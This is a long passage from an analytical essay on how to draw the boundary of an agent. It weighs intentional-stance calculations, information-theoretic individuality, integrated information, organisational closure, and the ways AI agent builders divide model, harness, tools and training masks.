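Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's work might offer a way to choose a frame, which is to pick the one that predicts or explains best. Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do, including the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the intentional stance, which treats the system as if it chose its actions based on beliefs and desires.

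*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs so far. An "agent" is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. A device description works better for a stone in flight, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The agent description is far shorter for AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go without looking ahead. The network contains a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" predicts its moves well.

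The calculation averages over all the devices, and separately over all the goals:

M_d = Σ w_d P(outputs | inputs, device d)
M_g = Σ w_u P(outputs | inputs, goal u).

The weights w say how plausible each device or goal is before anyone sees the behaviour, and each set of weights adds up to one. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

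Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move, and each agent tried to reach a balloon but sometimes made mistakes. These odds follow from the likelihoods they report:

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
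| Straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | device | about 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals can change | agent | about 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if goals can't change | device | about 1 trillion to 1 |

The verdict depends on the starting probabilities, but part of this dependence is harmless. For any starting odds,

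final odds = starting odds × M_g / M_d.

Someone who initially thought that only one such triangle in a thousand was an agent would, after seeing this one go straight to a balloon, put the odds at about even. Two people with different starting odds can convert one answer into the other, and they agree on the ratio M_g / M_d. Speeds measured in different reference frames can be converted in a similar way.

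The weights inside the two averages cannot be converted this way. The last two rows of the table describe the same path, but the answer reverses depending on whether the observer allows goals to change. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes setting the weights on goals either by treating all goals as equally likely or by favouring those with short descriptions. Xu and Rivera roughly approximate the average over goals by sampling policies uniformly, but consider the original definition more elegant.

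Using description length for everything causes a further problem if every computable device is allowed, because some devices simulate agents. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the simulating program, so the evidence for an agent can't grow beyond a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also penalise slow computation, and so penalise devices that simulate agents. But the agent descriptions include planning without any penalty for the computation it takes, so everything may now look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the goal's description. The correction is sensible, but it shows how much the result can depend on an adjustment made by hand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

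They also assume "a clearly identified system", so their method doesn't find a boundary. Nor can its likelihoods be used to compare boundaries, because they are about different data: M's outputs include what it writes in the notes, and the outputs of M and N together don't. To make the two descriptions comparable, we could ask which better predicts the totals that appear on the page. Suppose the page now requires cents and M has written this down in the notes. Someone who can read the messages between M and N will predict 24,000 whether they treat M alone as the agent or M and N together. Without access to those messages, they will do better to treat M and N as one agent that remembers. Whether one boundary gives better predictions than the other therefore depends on what the predictor can see.

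The predictive test can also give a different result from the causal test. Orseau and colleagues count a frozen policy network as an agent if assuming it has a goal predicts its moves well enough, but Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent by itself. The two definitions test different properties, so choosing whichever predicts best would favour the first without showing that the second is wrong.

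*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) prefers an alternative to the intentional stance. It treats a system as having goals when the system itself determines them, and it looks for laws specific to the agent at a coarse level of description. If this works, a system's goals won't depend on whether an observer finds it useful to attribute them, but an observer will still need to choose that level of description.

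### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Abel and colleagues in one respect. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

They argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also argue that goals may not lie entirely inside a system. A mouse could learn to look for something yellow and so pursue cheese without representing it as cheese.

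They also tested whether one could read a goal directly from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because different weights can implement the same goal, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifiers may be responsible. The result is also limited because, by their own account, Xu and Rivera's method examines activations, the signals inside a network as it runs, and not its raw weights.

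The claim about fit seems right, but it doesn't make the measurement subjective. How well a shoe fits depends on both the shoe and the foot, but people can still be wrong about it. Rajcic and Søgaard add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will "of course" find it. The results of Orseau and colleagues count against this. When they tested a triangle running in circles for goals, their method strongly favoured describing it as a device. Elsewhere, Rajcic and Søgaard are more moderate, accepting that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They also recommend simulating groups of agents to see how goal-directed behaviour develops.

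*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* cites both frame-dependence papers among recent work on defining agents but doesn't reply to either. It does suggest a partial answer to the worry that any behaviour fits some goal. Indifference between all outcomes fits even a rock's behaviour, but it makes no informative predictions, so we can exclude it as a goal without appealing to anyone's interests.

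Experiments can rule out other goals. Once the page starts to reward a wrong total, M should behave differently if it is trying to keep the total correct than if it is only trying to get a high score. An experimenter can also replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Each experiment distinguishes between some goals that had fitted the earlier behaviour equally well. But the experimenter has to think of the alternatives first, and there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

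## Criteria meant to hold whoever is looking

The dispute about frames is largely about goals, and three theories try to define the boundary of an individual without mentioning them. The first defines an individual as a set of parts that together predict their own future, the second as a set that loses something when divided, and the third as a set whose parts keep one another in existence. If exactly one set of parts in a system had such a property, no observer would need to choose the boundary.

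### How well a system predicts itself

Biologists disagree about whether to call worker ants and viruses individuals, because most worker ants never reproduce and a virus can't complete its life cycle without the machinery of the cell it infects. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues looked for a test that visitors to another planet could apply with little idea of what its life would look like. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future.

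Let S be the present state of a candidate, E the present state of everything else, and S′ the candidate's next state. The information that S and E together provide about S′ can be divided in two ways:

I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)
I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E).

The first line credits the candidate with everything it could have predicted by itself, and the surroundings get the remainder. The second line credits the surroundings first. Three of these terms serve as scores:

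- Organismal individuality is I(S; S′).
- Colonial individuality is I(S; S′ | E).
- Environmental determination is I(E; S′ | S).

The scores differ when S and E contain the same information, or when they are informative only in combination. If S and E are independent coin flips, and S′ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, neither flip predicts S′ alone, but together they determine it. The organismal score is then zero and the other two are one bit each. If S and E are instead the same coin flip and S′ copies it, the organismal score is one bit and the other two are zero.

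Krakauer and colleagues associate the organismal score with complex organisms that have adapted to their environment. They associate the colonial score with microbes that rely on continual interaction with their environment. They associate the third score with things like whirlpools, which outside forces sustain. Because the scores are in bits, individuality comes in degrees. Every way of dividing the world gets its own scores, so a cell and the body that contains it can both be individuals.

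To apply this to the example system, suppose someone records the state of each part at the end of every day. The notes N contain the unit the page takes, which is equally likely to be dollars or cents and never changes. M starts each day blank, reads the notes and uses that unit. The calculator C holds its last answer, which is unrelated to the previous day's. The page W shows one of eight equally likely amounts, which is unrelated to the unit and also never changes.

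| Inside | Organismal score (bits) | Colonial score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0 |
| M and N | 1 | 1 |
| M and C | 1 | 0 |
| M, N and C | 1 | 1 |
| M, N, C and W | 4 | 4 |

M alone has an organismal score of one bit because the unit it uses today predicts the unit it will use tomorrow, even though M forgets the unit overnight. Its colonial score is zero because the notes would predict tomorrow's unit without M. The colonial score therefore supports including the notes, which is the conclusion a defender of Otto's notebook would reach. But the score is the same with or without the calculator, and it is higher still for the whole system.

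This last problem is general, because neither individuality score can fall when a part is added, and adding anything with a memory of its own usually raises the score. The page in the example adds three bits just because its current state predicts its next one. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), a preprint of the same work, suggested adding parts to a candidate until its predictions stopped improving. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the scores can't detect precise boundaries without a penalty on size.

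The set with the best colonial score depends heavily on the penalty for each part. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the best set is M, N and W, which scores 3.7 bits. With a penalty of 0.6 bits, it is the page alone, which scores 2.4 bits. Neither set matches any of the four lines that put M inside and W outside.

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, normalised each group's organismal score for the number of species in it. They ran 10,000 simulations of evolving species at each of several mutation rates. Groups of five or six species scored highest at mutation rates up to 0.03, and groups of three did at 0.04. Just above that, single species scored highest, and beyond about 0.05 no stable populations formed. The boundary of the individual moves here because the ecosystem changes, but another way of normalising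 could still favour a different group size.

The calculator's contribution also depends on the time scale, and is zero with one reading a day. With one reading per message, M's question predicts the calculator's answer a step later, and the answer helps predict what M does next. Putting the calculator inside the boundary then raises the score if M doesn't keep its own copy of the question.

Krakauer and colleagues say that few of the right variables and time scales can be known in advance, and they expect the search for individuals to help identify them. They leave an algorithm for that search to later work. Krakauer also acknowledges in Santa Fe Institute's *What is an individual?* (2020) that "what we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing," and he compares natural selection to a measurement that favours certain forms of individual.

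### Telling a part from its copy

Suppose a backup program keeps an exact copy of the notes, and M never reads the copy. The copy predicts M's behaviour as well as the original does, so a score based on prediction can't distinguish them. But only editing the original changes how M acts the next day.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) bases its definition of individuals on this difference. The definition applies to cellular automata, which are grids of cells like the Game of Life. A region at one moment continues as a region at the next if the contents of each can be worked out from the other with only a few extra bits of description. Over many steps, the contents can change completely. Two such sequences of regions are separate individuals if disturbing one does not affect the other.

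Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces its planks one by one while somebody stores the old ones and builds a second ship from them. Before the planks come off, a change to the ship carries over into both later ships. After that, a change to the stored planks affects only the second ship. The original has therefore split in two, and nothing further determines which is the original.

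The definition applies to every region, so nobody has to choose a starting one. The result is individuals nested within individuals, as with Krakauer's scores. To pick out preferred sizes, Doubrovinski adds a test called autonomy. A region is autonomous if changes made inside it reach some later region in full, while changes made in a ring around it hardly reach that later region. Under one well-known rule that copies every pattern, no region is more autonomous than another of the same shape. Doubrovinski thinks a more interesting case would need a membrane that the system repairs after damage, and no such example exists yet.

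The theory also takes as given which cells an experimenter can set independently. In the example system, someone must first decide whether M is one thing to intervene on or several. According to the preprint, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, so the proofs in particular need independent checking.

### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, doesn't allow individuals to overlap, unlike the theories above. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) starts from a set of physical units, such as neurons, and measures how much their present state determines about the set's own causes and effects. It then measures how much of this information is lost when the set is cut into parts. The loss at the weakest place to cut is the system's integrated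 information, φₛ. Weak or one-way links between parts lower φₛ.

The theory's exclusion postulate then keeps only the set with the highest φₛ among all those that overlap. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes how repeating this on the remaining units divides a system into sets that don't overlap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M and N together score 0.9, that M, N and C score 0.6, and that every other set containing M or N scores less. M and N then form a unit, and no other set containing either of them is a unit. The calculator and the page have no direct link, so each could at most be a unit by itself. The result is a single boundary with the notes inside and the other tools outside.

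But the agent's boundary can change abruptly. If M's link to the page (W) strengthens until the pair scores 1.0, the notes (N) fall outside the agent, even if M and N still score 0.9. Whether the notes belong to the agent would then depend on M's connection to something other than the notes.

Finding the winner exactly is also impractical for large systems. With n units, the number of ways to choose a set and divide it into two parts is

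(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2.

That is 25 divisions for four units, about 1.7 billion for 20, and more than 10⁴⁷ for 100. Calculating the loss for each division takes additional work. Researchers have proposed shortcuts, including the method in *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019), but an estimate may not show which of two sets scores higher when their scores are close.

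The invented numbers also treated M and its tools as the units, whereas IIT is about physical causes. If M and C run on the same chip, the units might be transistors, and the winning set could include circuits that both programs use. If C moves to a distant server, the winning set is much less likely to include parts of both, because the link between the machines is weak, even though every message stays the same. Two circuits can also differ in φₛ even if they give the same output for every input. If signals in one of them only travel forwards, its φₛ is zero because its later parts don't affect its earlier ones. A circuit with feedback can score above zero. This is reasonable if consciousness depends on the physical mechanism, but it makes φₛ a poor guide to where a program ends.

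Biehl makes the related point that IIT's creators designed it for neural networks, in effect for the inside of an agent, not for finding agents in a wider world.

The argument for exclusion is that each experience is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more, so the physical system that has it must also have a definite edge. Critics can accept the first claim and reject the inference, since a definite experience might depend on something with a vague edge, or on several overlapping systems. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), earlier versions of the theory allowed overlap, and version 3.0 introduced the exclusion postulate. This late addition is awkward because the postulate is meant to follow from an obvious feature of every experience. Anyone who wants to know where a software agent ends, and has no view about whether it is conscious,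 also has little reason to adopt the rule.

Exclusion doesn't always select a single system. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* points out that the maximum could occur both at the level of neurons and at the level of whole lobes of the brain, and the postulate doesn't determine which level is right. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) notes that Φ, a second quantity that measures how much the selected system exists for itself, can depend on a choice between equally good causes and effects. This doesn't affect the boundary, because exclusion compares candidates by φₛ. The choice of units does affect it, and Doubrovinski, in what he calls a provisional comparison of theories, lists IIT as dependent on elements and scale.

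### Parts that keep one another going

A cell's membrane keeps its chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals rebuild the membrane. Theories of organisational closure define an organism by loops of this kind. A "constraint" is a structure that channels a process, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. A system is closed if its own processes regenerate the constraints they depend on, though it can still take in food and energy from outside.

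Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* explains their reasoning. If a system's boundary depended on another agent to draw it, that agent would need a boundary too, and so on without end. The paper itself is about how actions begin inside a system, and it takes the division between the system and its environment as given rather than developing this idea.

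López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, rely on closure more directly. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. Constraints act, wear out and get rebuilt at different speeds, so a snapshot can't show closure. They think this improves on definitions based on stability alone, which would admit flames, hurricanes and thermostats.

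A simplified version shows how closure could fix an edge. Draw an arrow from one part to another if the first helps to produce or repair the second. Parts belong together if the arrows lead from each of them to all the others and back. Two such groups that share a part merge into one, so for a given set of arrows the largest groups never overlap. In the example system, the result depends on who does the maintenance:

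| Who maintains what | Closed group |
|---|---|
| Engineers maintain everything | none |
| M repairs the notes, which hold the script that restarts M | M and N |
| As above, and M keeps the page correct | M and N |
| As above, and advertising on the page pays to keep M running | M, N and W |
| As in the second row, and M reinstalls C, which computes the checks that reveal damaged notes | M, N and C |

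The third row improves on the stricter version of Critch's self-perpetuation condition. That version put anything M maintains inside the boundary, so it had trouble excluding the page. Closure also requires the page to help maintain M. It is the only criterion so far that can put the notes inside and both other tools outside for a reason unrelated to how much they communicate.

The first row describes most software today. By this standard, a program that maintains none of its parts has no self to bound, so the question of whether its notes file belongs to it has no answer. The nearest closed system would be a larger one that includes the engineers. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly observe that an ordinary artefact, such as a hammer, gets its purpose from a user or designer, but they don't treat this as enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. *Boundaries and borders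 gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, distinguishes living systems from machines more sharply, on the grounds that only living systems continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries.

One could object that even M and N in the second row aren't closed, since both depend on a server that neither of them builds or repairs, much as a virus depends on a cell's machinery to copy itself. M and N are closed if the server counts as an outside resource, like food, but not if it counts as one of their constraints. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that such roles are assigned within an explanatory model and can change with scale. They also say that a closed diagram doesn't by itself show that anything physical realises it.

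Biehl describes a related difficulty in work by Randall Beer, who used closure to find the edges of gliders and other small patterns in the Game of Life. Sometimes a pattern briefly loses its closure or turns into a pattern with a different kind of closure. Covering these cases would take further decisions, and Beer gave no general definition of which patterns count.

Closure also places some of an organism's tools inside its boundary. A spider builds and repairs its web, and the web catches the food that keeps the spider alive, so each depends on the other. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein drew a Markov blanket around the spider and its web, and the Santa Fe Institute lists spider webs among colonial individuals. Otto's notebook may also qualify if he replaces it when it is full and would get into danger without it. But by the same reasoning, closure would include a carpenter's saw, and perhaps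 the carpenter's van, because the carpenter maintains them and uses them to earn a living.

A defender could require that the organism make the tool, not just look after it, which would keep the web and exclude the saw. A defender could instead require that the organism be unable to survive without the tool, but the result would then depend on the time scale, since a spider can survive one night without its web but probably not a whole season.

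## The lines that builders of AI agents draw

People who build AI agents have to divide them into parts to write, train and run them. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven systems, nearly all of them coding agents, and describe each in terms of seven subsystems: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensions that users can add. A sub-agent is another run of a model, with its own context, that the main agent starts for part of a task.

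On each turn, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: its instructions, descriptions of its tools, the conversation so far and perhaps stored memory. The model's weights turn this into new text. If that text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. When the context gets too long, seven of the eleven systems have a model write a summary to replace the older part.

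This definition makes the tools part of the agent because they are part of the harness. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary much closer to the model. In its framework for training agents, the environment runs the tools and determines what the model sees next, which may be the whole history, a selection from it or a summary. The code that prepares the summary is therefore part of the environment, whereas the previous definition includes it in the agent.

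### Whatever the model calls by name

In practice, builders most often draw the line at the interface. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for describing agents that different software can run. It treats a tool as a function with a name, description, inputs and outputs. The model picks a tool by its name and description. If M calls N, C and W in this way, all three are tools.

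But a memory feature can stop being a separate tool and still serve the same purpose. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes a version of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with a special tool for saving facts to a file that the harness loaded into later sessions. The version that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 no longer had that tool, and the model edited the file with its ordinary editing tool.

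The number of tools varies enormously. These counts come from Rombaut's study of 13 open-source coding agents and from Barbaste and colleagues:

| System | Tools the model can call | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | the program reads edits out of the model's text |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | a shell, which runs any command |
| Pi | 7 | offers four by default |
| Moatless Tools | 37 | about 15 in a typical session |
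| Claude Code | 43 | hides many until the model searches for them |
| Hermes | 69 | offers a different selection on each platform |
| OpenClaw | over 109 | a messaging assistant that leaves coding to other agents |

The tools' abilities vary much less. Rombaut found the same four (reading, searching, editing and executing) in every agent whose model directs the work. mini-SWE-agent gets all four from its shell. A count of tools therefore reflects how a builder packaged these abilities more than what lies outside the model.

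With three separate tools, whatever gets from the notes to the page passes through M. With a shell, however, M can write a command that copies the notes onto the page without reading them. Suppose the notes hold one of eight equally likely totals. M's command doesn't reveal which total it is, but after the copy the notes and the page share three bits of information. A boundary with the notes inside and the page outside is then no longer a Markov blanket, unless the copied text also counts as a message. Codex and OpenCode, two of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, can run scripts in which the model calls several tools, so one tool's result could go straight to another.

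A declared tool can also do nothing when the model calls it. Rombaut's study describes a version of Agentless whose editing tool always replies "File is successfully edited", so the reply gives the model no information about the file. The program applies the edits afterwards.

The interface line comes closest to a Markov blanket, with calls as the active boundary and replies as the passive one. These channels are real, and an engineer can check whether anything bypasses them. But the builder chooses which parts get a name and a schema (the list of inputs a call must supply), so this line has the same problem of too many possible boundaries.

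### What the tools do to the world

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their effects instead. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to language models. A language model sorted the tools, and 14 human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

| What the tool is for | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
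|---|---|---|
| Perception: reading data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analysing, planning, remembering | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changing something outside | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Stein estimates from downloads that action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Downloads record installations, not calls, and Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools.

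Calculators and memory both count as reasoning tools, so this scheme groups C with N and separates them from W, which M reads and changes. Of the schemes used in practice, this one comes closest to the boundary around M, N and C. However, the classification of the notes depends on how the builder supplies them. A dedicated memory tool counts as reasoning, but a general tool for file operations counts as action. mini-SWE-agent's shell would also count as action, even on a run where the model only used it to read.

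### Where the code runs

Amini and colleagues also sort tools by where they run:

- A ServerTool runs in the same environment as the agent.
- A ClientTool runs in the client's environment, which returns the result.
- A RemoteTool runs in an external environment, and the agent's runtime calls it over a network.
- An MCPTool comes from an MCP server.

The last type names a protocol and not a place, since people run MCP servers both on their own machines and remotely.

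If an engineer moves the calculator to a distant machine without changing its replies, M receives the same messages. Some harnesses make such moves easy. According to Barbaste and colleagues, an extension in Pi can send a tool's work to another machine without altering the tool. The move doesn't affect a blanket made of messages or make the calculator better at adapting.

Location matters for influences that bypass the messages. If the notes and the page sit on separate machines, they are unlikely to share a faulty disk, and a stray program on one machine can't easily overwrite files on the other. So the closest formal counterpart to location is Critch's measure of leakage. But location is only a rough guide to leakage, because a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, can separate two tools on the same machine.

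The execution line can give an odd result when applied to every part of a system. Agent Spec lets an agent use a model that runs on another company's servers. If the calculator runs in the agent's own environment, it falls inside the line while the model's weights fall outside.

### What training changes

To reward a model's actions in reinforcement learning, the training program has to know which tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) belong to them. Cheng and colleagues give each token a mask m, which is 1 if the token belongs to an action and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, training then minimises the loss

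L = −Σ mⱼ Aⱼ log π(yⱼ | everything before yⱼ),

where π is the probability the model gave to token yⱼ and Aⱼ is the credit that the token gets for the result.

Suppose M asks the calculator for 120 + 120, receives 240 and posts 240 on the page. The 240 that the calculator returns has a mask of 0, and the 240 that M posts has a mask of 1. The same sentence in the notes counts as M's action when M writes it and as part of the environment when M reads it back.

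*VerlTool* (2025) justifies the mask on the practical grounds that the model being trained did not produce the tool's text, and that including this text can destabilise training. *ReTool-Video* (2026), which trains a planner, masks both the tools' output and the output of another model, a "resolver" that rewrites the planner's actions.

There is a real causal difference between the parts that training updates and the parts it leaves fixed, and a line drawn there matches the test by adaptation fairly well. During training, the planner's rule changes when the rewards change, while the resolver's rule and the tools' rules stay fixed. After training, the line no longer matches the test, because a frozen M can adapt only through its context and notes, which this line puts outside the agent.

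The mask is a separate choice, and in 2026 several groups experimented with removing it. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that type commands into a terminal. Besides rewarding successful actions, they trained each model to predict the terminal's replies:

L = L(actions) + 0.05 × L(replies).

The table shows how often the agents solved a task at the first attempt on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 tasks.

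| Starting model | Replies masked | Replies included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% | 10.79% |
| An 8B model already trained on expert examples | 7.64% | 7.87% |

The gain almost disappears for the model that had already learned from experts. The weight on replies also has to stay small, because at 0.2 training could collapse into runs whose replies were easy to predict but useless.

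*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) removed the mask at an earlier stage, when the model imitates recorded examples, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. A small model's first-attempt success rose from 5.6% to 7.2%. For a model twice the size, first-attempt success fell from 12.3% to 11.0%, although the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. The paper also found that imitation training with the mask left the model worse at predicting the terminal's output than it was before that training. The mask is a convention, but it measurably affects what the weights contain.

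Other builders draw the line in between. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains the model only on selected replies and drops tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the replies, so knowledge of the tools is stored in that model rather than in the agent's weights or the tools.

### Tools that move into the weights

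A model that learns to predict a tool's output is closer to doing without the tool. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their models on 2,168 runs by a different, stronger model, so the models couldn't rely on having seen their own commands before. Qwen3-14B's average error in predicting the terminal's output (cross-entropy) fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on less familiar ones.

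If M learned to predict every answer the calculator gives, the replies would give M no new information, and M could stop calling the calculator. The ability to add would have moved inside the boundary around M alone, although the totals on the page would look the same. Training can teach M the calculator's fixed rule, but the notes and the page are harder to absorb because yesterday's note and this morning's edit didn't exist when training ended. A terminal is a mixed case, since its replies depend partly on fixed rules and partly on files that M may not have seen.

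Barbaste and colleagues see another sign of absorption in how agents edit files. Between April and July 2026, Mistral's coding agent dropped an editing tool that used approximate matching and adopted one that requires the model to quote the old text exactly. They take this as evidence that stronger models need less tolerance from their tools. But they note in a footnote that the earlier tool used approximate matching only to suggest corrections in its error messages, and never made an approximate edit. Other systems in their study tolerate more imprecision, including two that they added in July.

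### Tools with a model inside

Gemini CLI handles imprecise edits by putting a model inside the tool. If the text to be replaced doesn't match the file, the editing tool calls a language model to repair the request. The main model still makes a single named call. Rombaut found that AutoCodeRover uses a model call before the tools run. One model describes the searches to run in ordinary language, and a second model call converts this description into a form the tools accept.

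Whole agents can fill the same role. Rombaut found that several systems offer sub-agents to the main model as tools. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts. Some systems serve a complete agent through an interface designed for a bare model, so what one builder calls the model may contain another builder's harness and tools.

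*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds this flexibility into a protocol that can convert an agent, tool or environment into either of the other two. For example, a builder can package a research agent as a search tool, or turn a game environment into an opponent that adapts to the player. The first conversion changes how others call the agent but not how it behaves, while the second adds decision-making. A test based on adaptation would detect only the second change, but a boundary based on the interface moves in both cases.

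A tool's name and schema therefore can't show whether it is a calculator or another system like M, which might itself count as an agent.

### Whether the line is fading

Some of these authors argue that the boundary between a model and its harness is shifting as models improve. Barbaste and colleagues report that instructions are disappearing from the harness "as models internalize the norms". In April 2026, several coding agents had instructions not to commit changes (record them permanently in a project's history) unless the user asked. By July, the newest instructions for Codex had dropped this rule, along with rules against doing more than the user requested. If training now produces the same restraint, the source of that behavior has moved from the harness to the model's weights.

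But source code can show only that the instructions were removed, not why. Another explanation that Barbaste and colleagues offer is that builders have come to trust the models more. Mistral's agent now has instructions on how to commit, so the old rule was reversed rather than absorbed by the model. A direct test would run older and newer models without the instruction and count how often each commits without being asked.

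Benchmark scores give the argument some support. mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool and roughly 100 lines of code, reportedly solved at least 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, against 77.6% for the far larger OpenHands. The developers produced these figures themselves, with different models, so the comparison is loose. An experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Barbaste and colleagues cite, counts against the argument. It automatically improved a harness that started with only a shell. The gains came from tools, memory and the code between model and tools, and the improved harness also worked with other families of models, so those parts were still supplying something that the weights lacked.

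*ECHO* provides better evidence because it compares the same starting model under two kinds of training. Its measurements suggest that greater capability alone does not move the line. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents more successful at their tasks but barely changed how well they predicted the terminal's replies. Prediction improved sharply only when the builders chose to train on those replies.
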